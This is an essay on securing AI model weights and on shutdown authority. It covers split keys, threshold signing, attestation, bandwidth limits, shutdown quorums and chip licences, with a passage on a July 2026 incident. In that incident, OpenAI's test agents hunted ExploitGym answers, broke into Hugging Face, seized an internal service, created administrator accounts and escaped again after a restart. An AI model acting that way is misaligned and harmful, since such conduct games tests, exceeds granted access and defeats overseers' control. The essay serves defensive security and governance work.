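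Two people must authorise any operation on the most sensitive weights, and at least one must be a custodian. Custodians hold the highest of five sensitivity levels and undergo the deepest vetting, which includes interviews with them and their references. The company monitors them intensively and restricts what they can do after they leave. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in any area where staff can reach protected information.

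The draft justifies dual authorization partly by the limits of vetting. A private company can't investigate its staff the way a government investigates people for a security clearance, so it should assume that it will sometimes trust the wrong person. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

The draft also changes what people approve. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in "weight enclaves", where staff can't type commands interactively and must instead submit a program that others have tested and signed. An approver can therefore examine exactly what will happen to the weights, whereas an approver at Anthropic in 2025 seems to have judged mainly the person requesting access and their reason. This slows researchers down, because even a small change to their code has to be tested and signed again. The draft allows faster experimentation on the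 rest of the isolated network, outside the enclaves.

### Splitting a key between people

A company can enforce dual authorization with ordinary software that waits for two approvals. An attacker who takes control of that software, or an administrator who can change its settings, may be able to skip the approvals. The SL5 draft offers a cryptographic alternative called split knowledge, in which no single person has enough information to use the key.

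Cutting a key in half is a bad way to split it between two people. If each holds 64 bits of a 128-bit key, either could search for the other half. At a trillion guesses a second, the search would take about 107 days on average, compared with billions of billions of years for the whole key. And if either person loses their half, nobody can use the key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It is a threshold scheme, an arrangement in which any k of n holders can act together and fewer than k cannot. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and uses both numbers to define a line:

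f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 13)

Here "mod 13" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. The three people receive these shares:

- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17 − 13 = 4
- f(3) = 22 − 13 = 9

The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. Two points are enough to fix a line, so any two holders can work out the secret. From the first holder's share to the second's, the line changes by 4 − 12 = −8, which equals 5 (mod 13). Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

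The first holder can't do this alone. She knows that her share is 12, but the random number could have been 12 if the secret were 0, 11 if it were 1, and so on. Every possible secret fits exactly one random number, so her share, unlike half of a key, doesn't help her guess the secret, even with unlimited computing power. Real systems replace 13 with a prime number that may have nearly 80 digits.

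To require three people, the scheme uses a curve instead of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 5x + 3x² (mod 13)

The shares are now f(1) = 2, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 10, and the three holders recover the secret by a fixed formula:

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 6 − 9 + 10 = 7

Any two of them still know nothing about it. In general, a scheme that needs k people uses a polynomial whose highest power is k − 1.

Shamir's scheme treats all shares alike, so on its own it can't enforce the SL5 draft's rule that one of the two people must be a custodian. A developer could enforce the rule by choosing two random numbers that add up to the key, then giving one only to custodians and the other to everyone who may approve a request. Two engineers who aren't custodians couldn't then rebuild the key, because they would lack the custodians' number. The system would also have to check that a custodian doesn't supply both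 numbers alone.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

When two people combine their shares of a key, the whole key appears in the memory of the computer they use. Malware on that computer can copy the key, and the thief can then use it without either person. Splitting the key protects it well in storage but not during use, when an attacker already inside the network is most likely to be watching.

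Threshold signing avoids this by never putting the key together. In one family of signature schemes, the signature on a request is h^d, where h is a value computed from the request and d is the private key. If the first two holders have shares d₁ and d₂ of a key split with a line, then d = 2d₁ − d₂, so:

h^d = (h^d₁)² ÷ h^d₂

The first holder's device computes h^d₁ and the second's computes h^d₂. Each device sends only its result to a third computer, which combines the two into a normal signature. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly recover d₁ from h^d₁. Malware on the third computer could therefore obtain a valid signature for one request but couldn't sign another. The storage system that holds the weights would check the signature with a single public key before releasing them.

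The two holders' devices can also create their shares of the key jointly, so that the full key never exists, even during set-up. If someone instead generated the full key and split it, they could keep a copy.

A threshold signature doesn't show which key holders took part, so the developer would need separate records of each person's contribution to find out who approved a theft. Threshold signing also doesn't protect against malware that shows the holders a legitimate request while sending their devices a different one. Each device should therefore display what it is about to sign on its own screen, but many small hardware keys don't have one.

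This seems worth the extra engineering for access to weights, but it protects only the approval. A computer still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls that computer can steal them once they are decrypted.

### Software that reads the weights

Most reads of the weights are automated. A developer may serve a model from thousands of machines, and each must load the weights when it starts. If 5,000 machines each restarted once a week, they would load the weights about 30 times an hour, day and night. A person who had to approve every load would soon approve them without checking.

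Programs identify themselves to each other with machine credentials, such as secret keys or digital certificates, because they can't touch a hardware key or enter a PIN from memory. A developer can issue each machine a credential that lasts for minutes or hours instead of leaving a permanent password in a program's code, but the system that issues the credentials must still determine which machines should get one.

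A developer can base that decision on hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it is and what software it is running. In outline, a machine that needs the weights would go through these steps:

1. As the machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software it loads.
2. The key server, which holds the decryption key for the weights, sends a fresh random value.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random value with a private key built into its hardware.
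4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match approved software.
5. If they do, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.

A thief who copied the machine's files to his own computer would fail the fourth step, because he doesn't have the chip. An intruder who altered the software before it loaded would also fail. The SL5 draft would require attestation for the AI chips themselves. The chips would also have to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the computers they sit in.

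Existing chips don't fully meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on protections in a separate processor, and that vendors don't claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Chip makers take years to develop new features, so an AI developer that wants them by 2028 has to request them early.

Attestation also can't show that approved software is free of flaws. If the program that serves the model has a bug, an attacker may be able to make it send out the weights while every hash still matches. The draft describes a related problem, the composition attack, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted on their own. Verizon's figures on software vulnerabilities suggest that it would be a mistake for a developer to spend its whole security budget on logins.

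Stolen machine credentials can do damage without exposing the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key for work outside their assignments, and that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of finding out because the contractors had only been sending requests to its machines.

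### Insiders and data-centre staff

Two-party approval mainly defends against insiders, yet Anthropic promises little protection against the insiders who need that approval. ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic counts anyone who has persistent access to those systems, or can request temporary access, as sophisticated, even if they know nothing about hacking.

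Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 to a model, which made some critics suspect that it couldn't meet the earlier wording. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the wider exclusion and said that defending against such insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Two-party approval makes theft harder for an insider acting alone, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough.

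The definition also leaves it unclear who counts as an insider. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy's promise to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights must be in many of those companies' data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, Habryka argued, that company's own team could alter the access logs, get to the machines and extract the weights from memory. He thought there was only about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year, but that the policy promised protection anyway.

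Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners, but Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3 says that partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders and approval for access. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later message that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection.

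Another Anthropic employee agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka answered that almost nobody would expect "insider" to include another company's staff. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. The employee then said they had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. On that reading, the promise still covered data-centre staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

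Habryka seems right about the wording. The policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is much broader than authorised access to the weights, and Anthropic used the same phrase in February 2026. It is harder to judge whether a data-centre team could carry out the theft. Another participant in the discussion pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however privileged, could read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of breaking its security, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent this. His worry is reasonable, because the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim that the chips can withstand physical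 attacks. However, a theft on this scale would be a huge risk for a company that earns money from hosting the model.

An attacker in the data centre does not have to request access, so the engineer's hardware key and her colleague's approval do not stop them. Defences have to come from the chips, the building and the host company's controls on its staff. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines, with a target date of July 2027. It said these mattered more as it built its own data centres. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI models. That should help guard against its own engineers, but probably much less against another company's technicians.

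### Limits on outbound data

Someone who has got past every other control still has to move the file. The time this takes depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

For 2 terabytes at 100 megabits a second, this gives 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
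| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The limit doesn't depend on who is asking, so it works equally well against someone using a phished engineer's account, a dishonest engineer and a flaw in the software. Anthropic has not published its own limits. In 2025 it described them as preliminary and said it hoped to lower them until even a thief who had broken most of the other defences would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed. It also said that working out where data was leaving its systems had made it better at detecting attacks.

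Slowing a copy helps the defender only if somebody notices it in time. M&S took two days to discover its intruders. With the same delay, a thief copying model weights at 100 megabits a second would finish about four hours before being discovered. Anthropic's systems monitor for unusual traffic and can block it automatically. A patient thief would stay below the level that triggers an alarm, so the developer should also track the total data leaving over weeks or months.

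A thief could copy the weights faster by shrinking the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer time from 44 hours to 11. The copied model would probably be somewhat worse, but it might still be well worth stealing.

The developer can't lower the limit on outgoing data indefinitely, because a model that serves customers has to send them its answers. Text is compact, so a service that produced a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would need only about 32 megabits a second. But this is enough to carry 2 terabytes in under six days, so a thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could still get them out. Images and video need far more capacity, so a service that produces them is harder to protect with such a limit.

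Developers also have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example to a new data centre. The SL5 draft would place a physical bandwidth limit on each weight enclave and require staff to carry anything larger on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem. The drives would also be a new target for theft, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. A thief could not read a stolen drive without its encryption key, but the key is so small that no outbound bandwidth limit would stop someone from sending it out.

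## Who can order a shutdown, and how the order is authenticated

An order to stop a misbehaving AI system may have to take effect within minutes, whereas an engineer's request for access to model weights can wait. The first person to notice the misbehavior may be a junior employee on a night shift. The developer therefore has to decide in advance who may give the order and how the people and machines that carry it out can verify that it is genuine.

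### Shutdown authority and its two errors

Shutdown authority is the right to decide that an AI system must stop, and it obliges others to carry out that decision. The right and the practical ability to stop a system don't always belong to the same person. A data-centre technician may be able to cut the power but have no right to, while a chief executive may have the right but not know which machines to turn off. A shutdown credential links the right to the ability by giving whoever controls the machines evidence that the order came from someone with authority.

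Authentication of a shutdown order can fail in two ways. In a failed stop, someone with authority wants to stop the system but can't, perhaps because she has lost her key. In a false stop, someone without authority, such as an impostor, stops it. An authorized officer who misreads the situation can also stop a system needlessly, but authentication can't prevent that. Most changes to the required credentials trade one error for the other. Requiring a second signature, for example, makes false stops rarer and failed stops more common.

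Whatever balance the developer chooses, the AI system must never hold the credential that would stop it.

### From an order to a stopped machine

An order sent over a network can use the same kind of signature as a login with a hardware key. If an officer wanted to stop one group of agents, the process might run as follows:

1. Her computer writes an order that names the agents and the action, with a serial number and an expiry time.
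2. She enters her PIN, and her hardware key signs the order.
3. The control system checks the signature against its own list of public keys, so it doesn't depend on the company's main login service.
4. It checks that the order hasn't expired and that it hasn't already carried out an order with that number.
5. It stops the agents and sends her a signed confirmation.

Without the fourth step, someone who recorded a genuine order in March could resend it in June and cause a false stop. The confirmation in the last step only proves that the control system tried to stop the agents, so the officer should also check that they have stopped.

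If the network is down, the person ordering the shutdown may have to telephone a technician. The technician shouldn't rely on the caller's voice, because software can imitate it. He could call back on a known number and ask for the next word on a printed list that both of them keep, crossing it off afterwards. This is slow, but it has little in common with a signed order sent over the network, so one fault is unlikely to disable both.

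Neither method helps if an attacker blocks every message. To guard against that, the machines would need to shut down automatically when they receive no messages, which some researchers have proposed for AI chips.

### Factory stop buttons and nuclear locks

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action can trigger the stop and that the stop overrides the machine's other functions. Anyone who can reach the button may press it. Someone must then reset the button by hand before the machine can run again, and restarting it takes a separate, deliberate action.

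Emergency power switches in computer rooms are slightly more protected. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures, includes a control for cutting the power in an emergency. According to Open Security Architecture, which reproduces it, organisations must put the switches where authorised staff can reach them and protect them from unauthorised use. Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff* gives the stricter version for cloud services that handle sensitive US government data. It requires labelled switches near more than one exit, with covers to prevent accidental presses.

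A cover on a shutdown button prevents accidental presses but does very little against an intruder, who has to be stopped at the door. A factory button needs no password because the building already limits who can press it. If a developer put a button without a password on a network, anyone with network access could press it, so a networked button needs authentication. A developer could still install a physical button without a password in a guarded control room, which would help an officer who had lost her hardware key but could get to the building.

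A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. Weapon designers call this the "always/never" problem. From the 1960s, the United States fitted many weapons with coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone without the code from arming them.

Like the lock on a nuclear weapon, an AI shutdown control must always work for an authorized officer and never for an impostor. But the weapon stays safe if its lock jams, whereas a jammed shutdown control leaves a dangerous system running. The nuclear lock is therefore a better model for restarting an AI system than for stopping one.

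In one disputed account of missile codes, the US military cared far more about "always" than "never". Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Strategic Air Command had set its launch codes to eight zeros because it worried that real codes would delay a launch in wartime. He said crews had a checklist step to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. In 2014 the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had worked with the equipment, while the Air Force had better access to the records but an obvious interest in denying the story, so it is hard to know whom to believe.

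An argument about AI shouldn't rely much on this story. But the pressure Blair described is plausible, and Microsoft gave in to similar pressure when it stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage. Officers who fear being locked out of a shutdown control might well share a password or leave a key plugged in. The best way to prevent this is probably to make the official method easy enough that nobody wants a shortcut.

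### Easy to stop, hard to restart

The factory rule suggests that an AI developer should make stopping easy and restarting hard. A false stop is reversible and usually interrupts service for some hours, while a failed stop might let a system do permanent damage, including copying its own weights to machines that the developer doesn't control. An easy stop also lets an officer who is unsure halt the system while she investigates. A strict restart procedure requires somebody to find out what went wrong before the same thing can happen again.

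The main objection is that other people may depend on the system. A developer's customers might use a model to route emergency calls or run software that thousands of other companies rely on, and a sudden halt could itself be dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through updating a database may leave it unusable.

Strict restart rules also make mistaken shutdowns last longer. If two executives must review a written report before a model can restart, a mistaken shutdown that could have lasted 20 minutes may last two days. Staff who know this may hesitate to shut a model down.

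These objections are strong for a model with millions of users but weak for an internal experiment with none, which a single employee should be able to stop without asking anyone. For a public service, the developer could reduce the damage from a false stop by switching customers to an older model that it considers safe. It could also let one officer pause a particular group of agents but require more people to halt everything at once.

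NIST's catalogue supports some caution about requiring a second person. Under the current text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organisations should consider the risk of dual authorization when they need an immediate response to protect the public or the environment. The security company Tenable reproduces a stronger wording, apparently from an older edition, under which organisations "do not require" dual authorization in such cases. Database guidance on STIG Viewer (2012) gives the possible delay in getting the second approval as the reason.

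The change from "do not require" to "consider the risk" seems right for AI. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine has seconds and should not have to wait for a colleague, but there may be an hour to call one when a model behaves oddly in a test. However, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is built on the NIST catalogue, requires dual authorization for critical operations on the most sensitive models. A developer that adopts the draft should say explicitly whether stopping a model counts as such an operation, because a rule meant to prevent theft might otherwise slow down a shutdown.

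### How many people should have to agree

Suppose that five people hold shutdown credentials and the system stops when any k of them agree. Over a year, an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each holder's credential. In an emergency, each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable. If all these events are independent, the chances of the two errors are:

P(misuse) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5−i), for i from k to 5

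P(failure to act) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(5−i), for i from 0 to k − 1

Here C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. For instance, if the system needs two holders, it fails when nobody is reachable (0.1^5 = 0.00001) or when exactly one person is (5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.00045). The total probability of failure is 0.00046, or 0.046 per cent.

| Holders needed | Misuse in a year | Failure to act in an emergency | Holders an attacker must block to prevent a stop |
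|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.26% | 0.046% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |

Requiring all five keyholders to approve a shutdown would be unworkable, because the order would fail in two emergencies out of five and an attacker could block it by stealing one person's key.

The best number of required holders depends on how bad a failed stop is compared with a false one. Suppose a real emergency happens once every ten years. Moving from one required holder to two prevents about 0.2 false stops a year and adds about 0.000045 failed ones, so one holder is better only if a failed stop is more than about 4,500 times as bad as a false one. Moving from two to three prevents about 0.021 false stops a year and adds about 0.0008 failed ones, which is worthwhile only if a failed stop is less than about 26 times as bad as a false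 one.

If a system could cause a catastrophe, a failed shutdown may easily be 26 times as bad as an outage, so requiring three people looks excessive. It is much harder to say whether the ratio could reach 4,500. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to reach a second person, and that delay is a reason to require only one.

A developer can avoid part of this choice by requiring different numbers of people to stop and restart the system. Suppose any one credential holder can stop it and any two can restart it. If a restart takes two hours, a 22.6 per cent yearly chance of a false stop causes an average of 27 minutes of downtime a year. Requiring two people to stop the system would cut this to about three minutes. For many services, the extra 24 minutes a year seems acceptable if it lets one person act at once. If a restart takes two days, though, the average downtime with one holder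 is nearly 11 hours a year. In either case, the people who restart the system should first revoke the credential that stopped it, or the impostor can use it again.

All these figures assume that the events are independent, but common-cause failures can affect groups of people as well as pairs of factors. The five holders might use the same telephone network, attend the same conference or depend on the same help desk for replacement keys. If only one holder is needed, a 1 per cent chance that a single event puts all five out of reach would make the failure rate about a thousand times the figure in the table. Moving one of the five to another city might reduce this risk a great deal, but adding a sixth holder who attends the same conference would not.

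An attacker could also make the holders unreachable on purpose, by flooding their phones or damaging their keys just before he acts.

### A lost key and a jammed safe

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the people who invent such schemes, could not decrypt the result of its leadership election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could work together to learn how people had voted. One trustee permanently lost his part. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that it was now "technically impossible" to obtain the result. The announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list as *When your security is too secure*, calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

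According to heise online's *WTF*, the association's members seem to have thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. For the repeat election, the association decided to require any two of the three parts.

With the probabilities used above, a scheme that needs all three holders would fail 27 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for one that needs two of three. The chance of misuse would rise from 0.01 to 0.7 per cent. The change also lets two trustees collude, which the original design had specifically ruled out. A commenter on Schneier's post recommended three of five instead. That would have lower chances of both misuse (0.12 per cent) and failure (0.86 per cent) than two of three, but it requires two more trustworthy people.

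An association can rerun an election, but a shutdown officer may not get a second attempt. Nobody discovered the loss until the trustees needed the key. If every holder of a shutdown credential had to sign a harmless test message each month, the developer would usually find out about a lost key in time to replace it.

The people who manage the internet's root key had prepared better. The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses, and a set of digital signatures called DNSSEC lets computers check that those addresses are genuine. The signatures all depend on one root key, which staff and outside witnesses take out of a safe and use at regular ceremonies.

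IANA, the organisation that looks after the key, had planned a ceremony in El Segundo, California, for 12 February 2020. *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (IANA, 2020) explains that staff doing routine maintenance the day before found a fault in a safe's locking system, which left the key well protected but unusable. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported on 15 February that the safe was open, after work that had begun the previous morning. The ceremony was due to start that afternoon, local time, three days late.

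The delay did not interrupt the service. IANA had a complete copy of the facility in Virginia, and it normally prepared signatures about three months in advance, according to Domain Incite. A shutdown control can also have a second site, but it has to work without a three-month buffer.

The pandemic then threatened the next ceremony, in April. Domain Incite reported that DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July if the ceremony had not taken place. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes how four of the outside key holders sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) reported that the staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

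This was a sensible compromise, but it weakened the separation between the key holders and the organisation they were supposed to watch. The organisation also had weeks to plan it and announced it publicly. There would be much less time to improvise in an AI emergency, so the developer should write down beforehand who can stand in for an absent key holder.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

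The root signatures expire unless people renew them. Some researchers want AI chips to work in a similar way, so that nobody has to deliver a stop order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that this is necessary because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Petrie would build thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control some simple but essential part of the chip's work, and would go through these steps:

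1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The result is a licence that works only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

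A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an NVIDIA H100 chip.

With this design, most failures stop the chips instead of leaving them running. An attacker can keep a system running by cutting its connection to an ordinary shutdown control, but chips cut off from the authoriser eventually stop. They stop for good if the authoriser loses every copy of its private key, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. However, anyone who steals the key can issue unlimited licences and keep the chips running. To limit that damage, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to use the key together and giving different batches of chips different keys.

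Requiring several holders to renew a licence can also cause a mistaken shutdown if too few are available. Suppose that three of five people must approve each renewal. With the earlier probabilities, too few would be available 0.86 per cent of the time. If licences lasted a day and the holders had only one chance to renew each, the chips would stop by mistake about three times a year. If the holders had three independent chances on different days to renew each licence, fewer than one renewal in a million would fail.

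Longer licences also delay a deliberate stop. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal that might work on chips already sold, would let a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions. The chip could then keep running on its spare licences after the authoriser had refused to issue more. Such a system could eventually disable smuggled chips, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent breaking into another company's network.

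One feature of Petrie's design could help in an emergency. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a data-centre operator willing to cut the power for a moment could stop the chips immediately, and nobody could use them again without new licences.

People couldn't approve each licence by hand. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second. Software would have to issue the licences on the key holders' instructions. Somebody would have to order that software to stop issuing them, and the software would have to check whether the order was genuine. The licence system therefore moves the authentication problem to another computer, although that computer might be easier to protect than every data centre in the world.

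It is also unclear who should hold the keys. Petrie treats this as outside the scope of the design, but mentions national regulators or countries in an international agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) refers more generally to a "license provider", and says either national rules or company policy could authorise such a scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a central authority, which would give governments or international bodies a "controllable pause button".

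A developer that held its own keys could keep renewing its chips' licences when outsiders thought it should stop. A single government could use the keys to disable a rival country's chips, or those of a domestic company that it disliked. Keys held by a group of countries would be harder to abuse, but the members would have to agree on how many of them must sign each renewal. In a group of five, a single refusal would stop the chips if all five had to sign, while it would take three refusals if only three had to sign. Countries that depend on the chips would probably insist on the three-signature rule, while those that fear AI more might prefer to require all five.

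### What delayed OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills they were taking. OpenAI published a technical report in August that lets readers examine whether better detection or quicker authorization would have stopped the agents sooner.

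| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | After an internal software service fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
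| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence of a link to Hugging Face and stops the ExploitGym tests |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible. It finds and stops one further version on 29 July |

Detection failed for part of this period. The alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But the monitoring worked on 27 June. Staff knew agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and they decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

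OpenAI does not describe anyone who tried to stop the test but lacked the permission or credential. The delay in June seems to have come from a decision, so a better lock on the shutdown control would have made no difference. IANS takes a similar view in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). In fairness to the on-call staff, network scanning is normal during a test of hacking skills, and the danger is much easier to recognise afterwards.

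Unclear authority may still have contributed. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It now plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that not everyone knew this already, though the report doesn't show that any confusion delayed the response.

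The restart on 7 July is good evidence for making restarts harder. OpenAI had stopped the immediate problem, removed a shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed the tests two days after discovering the intrusion, and within about a day agents got onto the internet by another route. Requiring someone independent to explain the agents' behaviour before the restart might have prevented the breach, though it would have delayed the tests by a few more days. After 20 July, OpenAI stopped automatically approving even lower-risk hacking tests.

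Carrying out the stop also took time, and nine days passed between the first stop order and the shutdown of the last version. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also had to search for a version that nobody had listed, and no credential could have shortened that search.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Its monitoring system aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. This would work even if everyone were asleep, but a faulty monitor, or an attacker who can trigger alerts, could then stop tests unnecessarily. That seems a good tradeoff for internal tests, since no customers depend on them.

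OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. The pause rule may matter more than getting a warning sooner, because people did receive a warning on 27 June but had no rule requiring them to act on it.

### What the law requires

OpenAI wrote these rules for itself, and the law requires less. Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the stop provision did not yet bind anyone in October 2026.

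The provision also applies to particular uses of AI, so it wouldn't require a frontier model's developer to be able to stop the model everywhere. A separate part of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but taking a product off the market is different from halting it in an emergency.

The Act does not say how to check who is pressing a stop button. Its cybersecurity rule requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance, which would presumably cover an unauthorised stop. At least two people must usually confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such requirement for pressing the stop button, which fits the principle that stopping should be easier than going ahead.

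In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not stolen copies. The developer would also have had to describe when it would order a shutdown, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to promptly cut off customers who were training such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

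A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and does not require developers to have a shutdown control. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights and respond to serious safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

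A future law could set standards for shutdown credentials, but a detailed rule might do harm. Requiring two hardware keys for every order, for example, would prevent some false stops, but it would also forbid arrangements in which one person can stop the system and two are needed to restart it. It would probably be better to require developers to name who may stop each system and to show in regular, timed drills that those people can do it.

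## What courts and governments can compel

Governments can order people to unlock protected devices or data, and someone who refuses may go to prison. Officials might order an engineer to reveal a secret, such as her password, or to perform an act, such as pressing her finger on a phone. They might also demand the protected material, such as the files on the phone or a copy of a model's weights. Most of the court cases concern passwords and fingerprints for criminal suspects' phones. A government that wanted a company's weights could demand them from the company.

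### The American argument about passwords and fingerprints

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution says that nobody may be compelled in a criminal case "to be a witness against himself". People often conclude that police can force a suspect to give a fingerprint but not a password. The argument has four steps:

1. The amendment covers only communications that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial.
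2. A communication is testimonial if it states a fact or discloses information, in words or otherwise.
3. A suspect who states her password discloses something from her own mind, so stating it is testimony.
4. A suspect who has to put her finger on a reader discloses nothing that she knows, so this is not testimony.

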